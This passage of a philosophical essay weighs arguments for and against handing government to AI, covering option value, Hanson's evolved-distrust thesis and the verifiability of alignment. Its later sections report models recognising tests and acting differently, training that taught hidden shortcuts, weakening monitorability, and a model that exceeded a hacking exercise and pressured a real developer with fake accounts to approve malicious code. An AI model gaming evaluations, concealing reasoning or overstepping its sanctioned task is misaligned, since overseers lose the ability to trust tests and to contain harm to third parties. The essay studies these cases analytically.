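The United States still uses miles and pounds, although few people doubt that the metric system is better. Bostrom and Ord accept that the expense and disruption of switching can justify this. A handoff to AI would also be expensive and disruptive, since courts, ministries and elections are all designed for human decision-makers. However, the expense and disruption would be temporary, while any benefits would continue. People living under AI rule could make the same argument against returning to human rule with at least as much force, because they would have to train judges and ministers in a country where no human had done those jobs for generations. The argument therefore favours whichever arrangement is already in place.

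The argument from risk is that AI rule could turn out much worse than expected. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty is a reason against a change only if the possible harms outweigh the possible benefits when both are weighted by their probabilities. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could have foreseen some dangers but not literature or music. Human rule is risky too, and a wiser government might prevent wars.

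The harms of AI rule may well outweigh the benefits, particularly because people would find it hard to confirm that the AI systems were aligned. That would be a good reason to refuse AI rule, and it doesn't involve loss aversion. People already living under AI rule would have a weaker reason of this kind to refuse human rule. They would know more about what they were choosing, because they would have centuries of records of how humans govern, whereas we have no record of AI government. But they could also cite the wars in those records as a reason to refuse.

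### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

People can hand power to AI systems later if they keep it now, but under AI rule, by definition, they cannot take it back. Waiting therefore keeps an option open, which can be valuable even when a handoff looks likely to turn out well.

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI rule would be better than human rule by 10 units and a 20 percent chance that it would be worse by 20. An immediate, permanent handoff has an expected value of

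0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

Now suppose people could wait ten years and find out which it is, at the cost of one unit of the possible benefit. They would hand over power only if the news was good, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2.

Waiting is better even though the calculation counts losses and gains equally. If people could cancel the handoff as soon as it went wrong, after losing only 2 units, starting at once would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, slightly more than waiting. So the case for waiting in this example depends on the handoff being permanent.

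Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar argument in 2018 about what he called unaligned successors. He defines an aligned AI as one that tries to do what people want, so an unaligned AI might still have good aims of its own. Grilo (2023), in *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?*, quotes his conclusion. Christiano thought that even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, they should strongly prefer an aligned one, because it would give them more time to think before making any irreversible decision. The AI systems in the imaginary country might count as unaligned in his sense, since they have good aims but take no orders.

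Grilo asked why an unaligned AI would leave fewer options open. A commenter replied that some actions cannot be undone, and that an AI with randomly chosen values might be quick to take them. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* made the related point that humans who keep control can always create AI systems later with the preferences they want.

Bentham's Bulldog gives a reply close to a reversal test. He imagines someone arguing that we should not leave power in human hands unless we are sure, because doing so is irreversible. That argument fails because humans can hold power for a while and then pass it on. But he thinks AI systems could also hold power for a while and then pass it to humans, and he doesn't find it obvious that this order is riskier. He adds that humans have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

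If AI rule goes wrong because the AI systems have bad aims, those systems would have to give up power, and they would have little reason to do so. Humans who keep power can stop a planned handoff when they discover a problem. But this advantage disappears if the humans in charge are the problem. A dictator who used AI to make himself impossible to remove would leave his subjects with no more options than AI rule would. Option value therefore favours human rule only where people can change their government's course.

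In practice, Bentham's Bulldog accepts much of this. He would ideally make an early handoff reversible through a legal process comparable to a constitutional convention, an arrangement that would still count as human rule.

Option value favours human rule whether people start under human or AI rule, unlike transition costs, which favour whichever is already in place. People whose AI rulers offered them power could accept it and hand it back later, whereas a refusal might be final.

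Option value also justifies waiting only while people are learning something. Waiting does irreversible harm if patients die of diseases that a better government would have cured, and once good evidence was available, keeping the option open would no longer justify that harm. Option value therefore supports a conditional preference for human rule, and someone with a final preference needs a different argument.

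### Cohen's defence of existing things

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping an existing valuable thing even when something of greater value could replace it. Cohen thought that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first as a mere container for beauty. According to a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he also appealed to people's personal relationships with particular things, and to the idea that we should accept some things as given.

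A supporter of human rule could say the same about parliaments, juries and the long habit of self-government. She could grant that AI rule would be better and still object to the replacement. The reversal tests do not refute her, because they detect mistakes about which outcome is better, and she has not made that mistake. Her critics can still ask whether her bias is reasonable. Philosophy, et cetera (2008), a philosophy blog, compares it with love. We would not swap our friends for better ones, but that may only show that attachment distorts our preferences in fortunate, though not strictly rational, ways.

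Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not just about the value they contain, but doubts that this gives us a reason to refuse replacements. Suppose you own a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and lose it in acquiring another of her dresses, which is just as valuable for the same reason. Even if you care about such dresses for their own sake, it isn't obvious that you have much to regret.

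Another objection is that Cohen's principle can also count against reversing a change. Nebel imagines that All Souls, the Oxford college Cohen was fond of, starts to admit undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. If the college could reverse all this the next day, Cohen would surely want it to. But his principle gives a reason to keep the new All Souls, provided it still has some value of its own, and no reason to restore the old one. Applied to government, the principle would count against handing rule to AI, but might also count against returning it to humans afterwards.

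Cohen might have accepted part of this. According to another post on Philosophy, et cetera (2008), he believed that, personal attachments aside, we need not think badly of an alternative history in which something better had existed from the start. On that view, people who had always lived under AI rule would have nothing to regret.

A defender could answer that AI rule is only a tool for producing good results, like a well-run water company, whereas self-government is valuable in itself. Cohen's principle would then protect human rule but not AI rule. But her argument depends on self-government having a special value, which would make it worth having whether or not it already exists. Cohen also meant the bias he defends to have limits. It might justify refusing a slightly better government, but much less plausibly accepting wars that AI systems would have avoided.

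### How much of the preference loss aversion can explain

Loss aversion explains demands for moderately strong proof that AI rule would go well better than it explains demands for near-certainty. Suppose a successful handoff to AI would do as much good as a failed one would do harm. Someone who counts losses and gains equally should agree to the handoff once the chance of success passes 50 percent, and someone who counts losses double should agree at 67 percent. A person who insisted on 99 percent would have to count losses 99 times as heavily as gains. If failure would be ten times as bad as success would be good, the first two thresholds rise to 91 percent and 95 percent. So people who demand near-certainty probably do so mainly because they think failure would be catastrophic, and a critic would have to dispute that belief directly.

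An experiment modeled on the investment study could measure how much the starting point matters. Researchers would give everyone the same descriptions of human rule and AI rule, but tell one group that humans already govern, another that AI systems do, and a third nothing about who governs now. If support for human rule were much higher in the first group than in the third, status quo bias would be a good explanation. Participants would still be imagining AI rule while living under human rule, so their answers might understate the bias.

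Some people would presumably choose human rule in all three groups. In the numerical example, a person who counts losses double would leave AI rule only if she valued self-government at more than 20 units, twice the welfare she would give up. Loss aversion cannot explain the preference of someone who would leave, because it favors staying under AI rule. She may value self-government for its own sake, object to a power that nobody can hold to account, or distrust AI systems whichever form of rule she starts under.

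## Evolved distrust of outsiders

Some people would be uneasy about AI rulers even if they had grown up under them, because AI minds seem alien. Robin Hanson thinks this unease comes from an old instinct that AI systems mistakenly trigger. In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, he compares the unease to the fear that raises the hairs on people's necks when they meet something powerful and unknown. He thinks people feel uneasy in this way when they hear that AI systems may one day differ greatly from us and become very capable, perhaps quickly.

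### Hanson's argument

Hanson develops the argument in that post and in a 2023 essay, Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Evolution gave humans a wariness of other creatures that grows with their strangeness and power.
2. Natural selection also favours creatures that favour their own descendants, even descendants very unlike them.
3. Our ancestors had little chance to help anyone beyond their great-grandchildren, and until recently they had no way to help descendants without DNA. Humans therefore never evolved an instinct to favour such descendants.
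4. Future AI systems will be our descendants.
5. The wariness therefore misfires when people direct it at AI.
6. Few moral thinkers defend acting on raw fear of those who are different.
7. The wish to control AI therefore lacks support.

In *Fertile Factions*, Hanson suggests how the misfire came about. Selection can reward loyalty to a nation or a religion, because its members tend to share more of your genes or ideas than outsiders do, but not loyalty to your own generation against later ones, where your genes and ideas are just as common. Hanson suspects that humans learned to favour many particular groups and then generalised to favouring whoever seems similar. He compares this to the sex drive, which evolved for reproduction but also leads to a lot of sex that cannot produce children.

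Hanson wrote mainly against regulating AI and against what he regards as enslaving or brainwashing it. His argument also applies to government because permanent human rule would mean permanent control over AI systems. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, published in Quillette, he considers a future in which AI systems gradually grow richer than humans, who live comfortably but are no longer central to running civilization. He notes that many critics would find this unacceptable even if the AI systems had earned their positions fairly.

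### Evidence for an evolved distrust

Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety*, a 2017 essay by a psychologist, describes how such an instinct might have evolved. Before there were courts and police, strangers could kill you, so it helped to notice small signs of them. The tracks of twenty people were more alarming than the tracks of one, and a sophisticated weapon more alarming than a fishing pole. The essay suggests that people now react in the same way to aliens, ghosts and AI. In ghost stories, for example, ordinary people usually become intent on harming others after they die.

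However, stories about ghosts are weak evidence about attitudes to government. And if the fear does grow with a stranger's capability, it at least partly tracks real danger, because a capable enemy is more dangerous than an incapable one.

Experiments on how people sort each other into groups give Hanson only partial support. *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin* (Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby, 2014) uses a memory test in which participants watch eight people talk and then try to recall who said what. If they confuse two black speakers with each other more often than they confuse a black speaker with a white one, they have been sorting the speakers by race, perhaps without noticing.

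In earlier experiments with this test, the speakers were men from two racially mixed basketball teams having an argument. When all the men wore grey shirts, participants sorted them by race with an effect size of 0.67. When each team had its own shirt colour, sorting by race fell to 0.49 and sorting by team rose from 0.31 to 0.79. With a different set of men, sorting by race fell from 0.57 to 0.15, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Pietraszewski and colleagues then replaced the argument with a friendly conversation between members of two charities, all in identical shirts. Sorting by race weakened again and sometimes disappeared, but sorting by sex did not change.

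They conclude that the mind keeps track of who cooperates with whom, and uses race only where race seems to predict this. If they are right, people would care about an AI system's strangeness mainly as a clue to whose side it is on, and an AI that had worked alongside them for years might come to seem like an ally. That would make the instinct a better guide than Hanson suggests. But all the speakers were human, and the test measured how people remember others, not how much they trust them.

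According to another theory, our ancestors avoided strangers because strangers carried unfamiliar germs. This would support Hanson's argument, since people can't catch diseases from an AI and a distrust with this origin would clearly be misfiring. Researchers once had a fair amount of evidence for the theory. For example, Canadian students made to think about disease expressed more negative attitudes towards immigrants who seemed foreign to them. *Distrust As a Disease Avoidance Strategy* also links a strong motivation to avoid germs with negative views of immigrants.

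Larger and more careful studies have mostly failed to find the predicted effect. Van Leeuwen and Petersen, in *The behavioral immune system is designed to avoid infected individuals, not outgroups* (2018), asked more than 3,500 people in the United States and India how comfortable they would be with physical contact with a man in a photograph. Participants were less comfortable with men who looked ill, whatever the men's ethnicity. Another researcher reanalysed the data and found that participants were more comfortable with men who resembled those in their own community, which seemed to support the theory after all.

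Fan, Tybur and Jones (2022) therefore ran a stricter test with 1,533 people in China and 1,371 in Britain, reported in *Are people more averse to microbe-sharing contact with ethnic outgroup members?* Participants were again less comfortable with microbe-sharing contact when the other person showed signs of infection, but not when that person was of the other ethnicity.

The pandemic provided a test outside the laboratory. Fan, Tybur and Van Lange (2024), in *Salience of infectious diseases did not increase xenophobia during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed people in the Netherlands four times. Average concern about disease fell from 5.00 out of 7 in May 2020 to 3.91 in June 2022, yet attitudes to immigrants stayed about the same. People who were more easily disgusted in general viewed immigrants slightly more negatively, but an immigrant's behaviour mattered much more. Participants rated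 immigrants who embraced Dutch social norms at 5.29 and those who rejected them at 3.92.

*A meta-analysis of perceived infectability, germ aversion, disgust and outgroup perceptions* (Howard, Davis and Serviss, 2026) combined 74 sources and found no significant relation between how vulnerable to illness people feel and how they see outgroups. Aversion to germs was related to views of outgroups, so the theory that distrust of outsiders evolved as a defense against disease may be partly right. Tests for inherited aggression toward outsiders have also had disappointing results. *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression* (Mifune, 2022) reports that people have repeatedly shown no hostility to outsiders in a game designed to reveal it. Stressing that attacks would benefit the participants' own group did not provoke it either.

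None of these studies tested wariness of powerful non-human minds, so they do not refute Hanson's first step. They do show that inferring an instinct from a plausible story about our ancestors is risky. Even if the instinct exists, people have to learn what counts as unfamiliar. Kusche and Barker (2019) make this point about the germ theory in *Pathogens and Immigrants*, arguing that it leaves plenty of room for education, public policy and rhetoric to shape prejudice. Children who grow up talking to AI systems may therefore not find them strange.

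Hanson also offers his own evidence in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, where he observes that people who feel partial to humans tend to think that AI systems will be selfish, deceptive and good at plotting together, that human nature will change slowly, and that goodwill keeps the peace among humans. He thinks these correlations would be puzzling unless partiality explained them. But several of these opinions support one another. For example, someone who concludes that goodwill mostly restrains people has a reason to worry about minds that may lack it. Hanson accepts that noticing differences can also cause partiality, so the correlations alone can't show how much of the worry is prejudice.

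### Whether AI systems are our descendants

Hanson says he uses the word "descendant" literally. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defines a thing's descendants as similar future things that it causes to exist and that tend to cause more such things in turn. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants, though not very valuable ones. Computer viruses and novels can be descendants too. Hanson also argues that culture has shaped humans more than DNA has for at least the last ten thousand years, so he uses "genes" for whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. AI systems are inheriting our humour, music, laws and love of liberty, so on this definition they inherit our genes.

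*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics (the study of how ideas spread by copying), argues that Hanson confuses two kinds of inheritance. It says that humans carry several lineages, each of which reproduces in its own way. AI systems will inherit our ideas but not our DNA, unless someone goes to great lengths to preserve it. People who resist them are therefore not making an evolutionary mistake, because one of their lineages is competing with another. The post adds that Hanson's definition of descendants would include the bacteria we excrete.

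This objection seriously weakens Hanson's argument. The evidence that selection favours love of one's descendants comes from parents and children, who share DNA. AI systems are our descendants only through culture, and it is much less clear that selection favours sacrificing yourself for whatever carries on your culture. Cultural evolution has also spread constitutions, elections and revolts against rulers whom nobody could remove. If inherited culture matters most, Hanson has to explain why we should care more about passing on our jokes than about keeping these checks on rulers.

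Hanson compares opponents of AI to people who want to ban space travel because settlers might one day outnumber everyone on Earth. He finds such a ban silly, since the settlers would be our descendants, but he makes an exception for people who expect to be worse than average at passing on their genes or ideas in the new territory. When the new territory is AI, the exception covers everyone as far as genes are concerned, because a government of AI systems, unlike a colony on Mars, would contain no human DNA.

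Hanson defines descendants broadly, but he would indulge some more than others. He gives priority to those that inherit more from us, need our support more, are likelier to spread widely, and do less harm to our other descendants. An AI system that harmed our grandchildren would deserve less indulgence for that reason, so we can't decide how much to indulge AI systems without knowing how dangerous they are. One commenter on *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* pointed out that humans also inherited defences against predators, parasites and hostile tribes, and thought that advanced AI was much more likely to resemble one of these threats than a loving great-great-grandchild.

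### Why evolution's verdict should matter

Even if Hanson is right about descent, and natural selection would have made us fond of AI systems given enough time, it isn't obvious why we should care. People use contraception without feeling that they have failed natural selection. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, imagines creatures that care only about spreading their genes. They would have sex only to reproduce, and grandmothers too ill to babysit would kill themselves. Few people would think such creatures had better values than ours.

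Hanson calls the fear of AI a "huge evolutionary mistake", meaning that it does not help us spread what he calls our genes. A debunking argument needs a different claim, that the fear does not track whether AI rule would be bad. An instinct could fail to spread our genes and still be a good guide to which rulers will mistreat us. It could also be a bad guide that helps to spread our genes, as when a man's hatred of a neighbouring tribe that has done nothing wrong leads him to take its land.

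Hanson anticipates that some readers will want to do what is right, whatever evolution favors. He answers that few moral thinkers endorse acting on deep-seated fear of others whose only "crime" is that they might one day be different. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he adds that a lesson of moral philosophy is to trust our intuitions less, especially those that may hide a bias towards ourselves or our own group.

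This answer makes the story about descendants unnecessary. If raw fear is a bad reason to control someone, it is a bad reason whether they are our descendant, a visitor from another planet or a neighbour. The answer also depends on describing the opponents accurately. Someone whose only reason for preferring human rule is that AI gives her the creeps should be less confident once she suspects where the feeling comes from. But many opponents say that AI rulers might be dangerous and that nobody could then remove them. They fear something specific, and moral thinkers often endorse acting on such fears.

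Hanson's explanation is most useful in the imaginary country, where the AI systems are well aligned by stipulation. *Irrational AI-nxiety* mentions the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, where people's palms sweat even though they know they are safe. Someone who still feels threatened, though she accepts that the AI systems are good and doesn't object to rulers whom nobody can remove, may be reacting in much the same way.

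### False alarms and missed threats

An instinct that is usually wrong can still be worth following. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why with the example of a noise that might be a lion. Running away costs 100 calories, whether or not there is a lion. Staying costs 10,000 calories if there is one, so the expected cost of staying is 10,000 times *p*, where *p* is the probability of a lion. Running away is better whenever

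100 < 10,000 × *p*, or *p* > 0.01.

An animal that runs from noises with a 1 percent chance of being a lion will run needlessly 99 times out of 100, but it is still right to run. Similarly, people tolerate smoke detectors that go off when toast burns, because a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm.

The same reasoning applies to AI rule, except that refusing it causes a loss only if the AI systems would have ruled well. If *G* is the loss from refusing good AI rulers, *L* is the loss from accepting bad ones, and *p* is now the probability that the AI rulers would be bad, refusal is better when *p* is greater than *G* / (*G* + *L*).

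| Cost of refusing good AI rulers | Cost of accepting bad AI rulers | Refuse if the chance of bad rule is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |

If a missed threat is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, as in the first row, a supporter of human rule can admit that AI rule would probably go well and still be right to refuse it. The debunker may be correct that the supporter's distrust is usually a false alarm, but a good alarm system also gives mostly false alarms when missing a threat is that much worse.

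However, the two errors may not differ so much in the harm they do. An animal that runs from the wind loses a little energy, but a country that turns down much wiser rulers might lose a great many lives to wars and diseases those rulers would have prevented. Supporters of handoff who expect enormous benefits would put the choice in one of the lower rows. A defender can reply that refusing today can just postpone the handoff, which makes a false alarm much less harmful. So the argument justifies caution for now better than it justifies permanent human rule.

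For our ancestors, too, misplaced distrust may have been about as harmful as misplaced trust. Fan and colleagues note in their study of contact between ethnic groups that avoiding strangers also meant missing out on trade, mates, territory and knowledge. If those losses were large, selection would not have favoured distrusting outsiders so readily.

*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) distinguishes cautious choices from distorted beliefs. A woman who sees something long, dark and thin in a forest makes a cautious choice if she steps around it because stepping on a snake would be worse than avoiding a stick. She may know that it is probably a stick. She has a distorted belief if she tends to see snakes where the evidence doesn't support it. She may have inherited this tendency because her ancestors faced the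 same unequal costs, and she may keep it even in a city without snakes.

A debunker can object to a distorted belief about AI rule, but not to a cautious choice against it. If someone rejects AI rule because she thinks a 5 percent chance of disaster is too high, she has made a cautious choice, and critics should argue with her about the estimate and the stakes. But if she feels sure that AI rulers would be hostile and can't say why, her belief may be distorted.

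People can also make both mistakes at once. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.5 percent chance that AI rule would be bad, but fear leads a person to estimate 5 percent. If she then applies the 1 percent threshold, she will refuse AI rule when she should accept it, because she has counted the danger of missing a threat in both her estimate and her threshold.

It is uncertain how often inherited biases distort beliefs in this way. In Efferson and colleagues' model, people's beliefs often moved towards the truth as they gathered information, unless the bias was strong. Their experiment tried to trigger a supposed tendency to see hidden agents behind events, but this had no detectable effect on people's choices. In *The smoke-detector principle of pathogen avoidance* (2025), van Leeuwen, Jaeger and colleagues looked for a link between false alarms and prejudice in 1,450 Americans, who judged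 from photographs whether people were ill. Participants who saw illness too readily were more prejudiced against only one of four groups with an unusual appearance, people with facial disfigurements. Even that link disappeared when the researchers took into account how readily participants saw people as criminals.

The smoke detector principle also has an ugly history. Efferson and colleagues open their paper with the Christians of early modern Europe who executed thousands of innocent people as agents of Satan. Anyone who believed that a single real witch could ruin a village might have thought a few false alarms acceptable, but the accused suffered for them. False alarms about AI would harm AI systems, if they have interests, and the people whom a better government would have helped. A defender of human rule has to count those harms, and she also needs some evidence that the threat is real.

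### Carlsmith's reply to Hanson

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith takes Hanson's charge seriously and tries to state it precisely. As Carlsmith reconstructs it, people who worry about AI fear future AI systems much more than future humans. They think AI systems are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, so he concludes that the extra fear of AI is arbitrary partiality towards humans.

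Before assessing this, Carlsmith argues that the people most worried about AI are not prejudiced against machines. Yudkowsky and others like him are generally willing to care about the welfare of digital minds and don't object to their being made of silicon.

Carlsmith also points out that some differences are good reasons for fear, and that "not all fear is hatred". Suppose Bob, unlike you, likes murdering people. If he gets a lot of power, you are right to fear for your children, and often right to try to control him. Carlsmith accepts that people have a long history of mistaking harmless strangers for people like Bob, but tolerance doesn't require ignoring the difference between a murderer and a neighbour with odd customs.

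The dispute then depends on whether AI systems will be more dangerous than future humans. Hanson gives two main reasons to think they won't be. He expects companies to design AI systems to think and act roughly like humans, so that they fit into jobs made for humans. He also thinks the threat of punishment and disapproval does more than kindness to stop most people from stealing and killing, so the same threats should restrain AI systems.

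Carlsmith finds these reasons insufficiently argued. An AI system can work well in an office without having values like its colleagues', and, as he notes, the law may stop protecting humans once AI systems hold most of the hard power. This second problem is especially serious for AI rule. A judge can jail a thief because the thief is weaker than the state, but under AI rule the AI systems are the state, so no human court can overturn what they do.

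Hanson could answer that AI systems would restrain one another. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that clever people could probably defeat everyone else in a fight, but never try because they don't think of themselves as a team. AI systems may also have rival interests and no particular loyalty to AI as such. Another commenter replied that this assumes many of them are reliably aligned, and that otherwise the result might be much the same for humans whether or not the AI systems were united. Rivalry among rulers has often protected their subjects, though subjects have also been harmed in the fighting.

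Competition could even make AI systems more dangerous. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources, an argument Boudry and Friederich discuss in *The Selfish Machine?*. *Irrational AI-nxiety* predicts the opposite, because humans will shape AI as they shaped dogs. Which prediction is right depends on how people train AI systems and which ones they keep, and it is hard to confirm what values a trained system has.

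Carlsmith's objection shows that Hanson's argument cannot justify dismissing worries about AI without examining them. Whether the fear is appropriate depends on whether AI systems will be more dangerous than future humans, not on whether it came from instinct or careful reasoning. The evolutionary explanation still matters to someone who treats her own unease as evidence of danger, because she needs to know how often she would feel it around harmless AI systems.

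### The values of future humans

Hanson's best point is that human values change too. They have changed enormously over history, and he thinks reason had only a modest influence. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says values about work, family and death changed through fights between factions, after which the winners told stories about why everyone should be pleased. He expects such changes to continue and speed up even without AI. *AI is Acceleration* adds that descendants have always changed their values against their ancestors' wishes and eventually won most conflicts with them. If our great-great-grandchildren will have values we would hate, it seems arbitrary to fear AI systems for the same reason.

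Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how much past people would object to our values if they could think them over. But he is willing to suppose that human values will drift until future people are like "paperclippers", imaginary agents who care only about making paperclips. Someone who wants the future to be valuable would then have a reason to exert more control over future humans, but no new reason to relax about AI.

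Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would also be glad that nobody had prevented them from existing. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this test, since he denies that reason drove most of the change in values since then.

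Carlsmith still feels uncomfortable about controlling the values of future people, and he thinks Hanson is right to connect this with controlling the values of AI. But he doesn't accept that all such control is brainwashing. If you divert a rolling boulder from a button that would create one person to a button that would create another, you haven't brainwashed the first person. He concedes that AI training is less innocent than this, because it doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch.

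Value drift is a serious problem for someone who supports human rule to preserve the values of people alive today, because human rule can't guarantee that those values will last. It is much less of a problem for someone who wants each generation to govern itself, since she already accepts that later generations will decide differently.

Value drift is also a problem for supporters of AI rule. Hanson expects the values of AI systems to keep changing after they come to dominate the economy, with less and less influence from humans. AI rulers that were well aligned when they took power might therefore not stay aligned. People who dislike how their society's values are changing can at least campaign against the change and vote out its supporters, but they could not vote out AI rulers.

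## Distrust of AI whose alignment cannot be verified

Someone can refuse AI rule without finding AI systems strange. She may think that a particular AI would probably govern well, and still refuse because nobody can confirm what it would do once people could no longer remove it. People often reason this way about one another. A family that has employed the same accountant for years, and checked his books every spring, might still decline to give him permanent control of its savings, because a dishonest accountant who knew about the checks would also have kept good books.

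If people prefer human rule because they cannot verify an AI's alignment, the debunking argument's causal premise is false, because doubt about an AI's alignment can track the truth as long as it responds to evidence about the AI.

The family's reasoning needs no technical knowledge. People learn from employers, landlords and politicians that good conduct under supervision is a poor guide to conduct without it. People who dislike the idea of AI rule could therefore have this reason for refusing it even if, as a critic might object, most of them have never read a safety report and so can't be moved by evidence about AI. This doesn't show that it is their actual reason.

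### How much a passed test shows

Suppose a woman is 0.7 confident that an AI is well aligned, and her country then tests it. A well-aligned AI would pass with probability 0.99. A misaligned one would usually give itself away, and would pass with probability 0.10. If the AI passes, her confidence should rise to

(0.7 × 0.99) / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.10) = 0.693 / 0.723 ≈ 0.96.

Now suppose that a misaligned AI could recognise the test and behave well until it was over, so that it would pass with probability 0.95. Her confidence after a pass should then be

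(0.7 × 0.99) / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.693 / 0.978 ≈ 0.71.

The AI did equally well in both cases, but she learned almost nothing in the second. The table lists her confidence after a pass and after a failure for these and two other values.

| Chance that a misaligned AI passes | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
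| 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the third row, she should still be alarmed if the AI fails, even though a pass hardly reassures her. Tests that an AI can recognise are still worth running, because a misaligned AI sometimes slips up and fails them.

In practice she will not know which row applies. If she thinks a misaligned AI is as likely as not to recognise the test, then the chance that such an AI passes is the average of 0.10 and 0.95, or 0.525. After a pass, her probability that the AI is aligned is about 0.81.

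More testing adds little confidence when a misaligned AI is likely to pass. If a well-aligned AI passes a test with probability 0.99 and a misaligned one with probability 0.95, each pass multiplies the odds that the AI is well aligned by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. It would take 56 passes to raise the odds as much as a single pass would if a misaligned AI passed with probability 0.10. Even this figure assumes that the tests are independent, but an AI that recognises one test will probably recognise others of the same kind.

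These differences can decide whether she accepts AI rule. Suppose she uses the earlier threshold of 91 percent, which applies when failure would be ten times as bad as success would be good. If she treats success as the same thing as alignment, she should accept after a pass in the first row and refuse after a pass in the third, even though her values, loyalties and instincts are the same in both.

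AI rule also raises a problem that better tests may not solve. People most need to know how the AI would behave if nobody could remove it, but they can remove it during any test they are able to stop. They could try to convince the AI that it already held permanent power, but that would require deceiving a system meant to be intelligent enough to run a country.

### Verification in late 2026

Some AI models can already recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest flagship model showed more signs of recognising tests than the model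 before it.

An AI's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the AI does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for how consistently a model behaves whether or not it believes it is being tested. A perfectly invariant AI could recognise every test without making the results any less informative.

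Anthropic has looked for such an effect by examining its models' internal activity during simulated audits. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded that the model's awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell which row of the table applies.

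A model's reasons for behaving well matter too. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes a line in which Google's model of that name decided against what it called a compiler hijack. The reason it gave was that "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". An observer who saw only the model's actions would have recorded good behaviour. But fear of exposure would no longer restrain a model under AI rule, when exposure would have no consequences. One line is weak evidence, though, particularly since what a model writes is not always what drives its behaviour.

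That limitation affects the main alternative to watching what models do, which is to read the reasoning they write before they act. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model wrote about shortcuts less often but took more of them without mentioning them. Google gives this as an example of why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning. Paul Christiano (2026), who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, warns more broadly in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

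Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such accident. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that let overseers catch an AI doing something undesirable, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. One reason is that models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

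Lindsey's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had made a similar change by the end of 2025 (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

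More encouragingly, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread older evidence as showing that models store ideas in a hopeless jumble. From preliminary checks of one open model, he estimated that roughly 90 percent of the units he examined had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers this an important advance but denies that it means researchers will soon solve interpretability. Researchers could also know what each part of a model does without knowing what the whole model would do with permanent power.

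These findings mostly concern the second probability in the calculation, the chance that a misaligned AI would pass. They do not show that current AI systems are misaligned.

### The incident in AISI's tests

A 2026 case shows how hard test results can be to interpret. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and some of Anthropic's usual safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one instance it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

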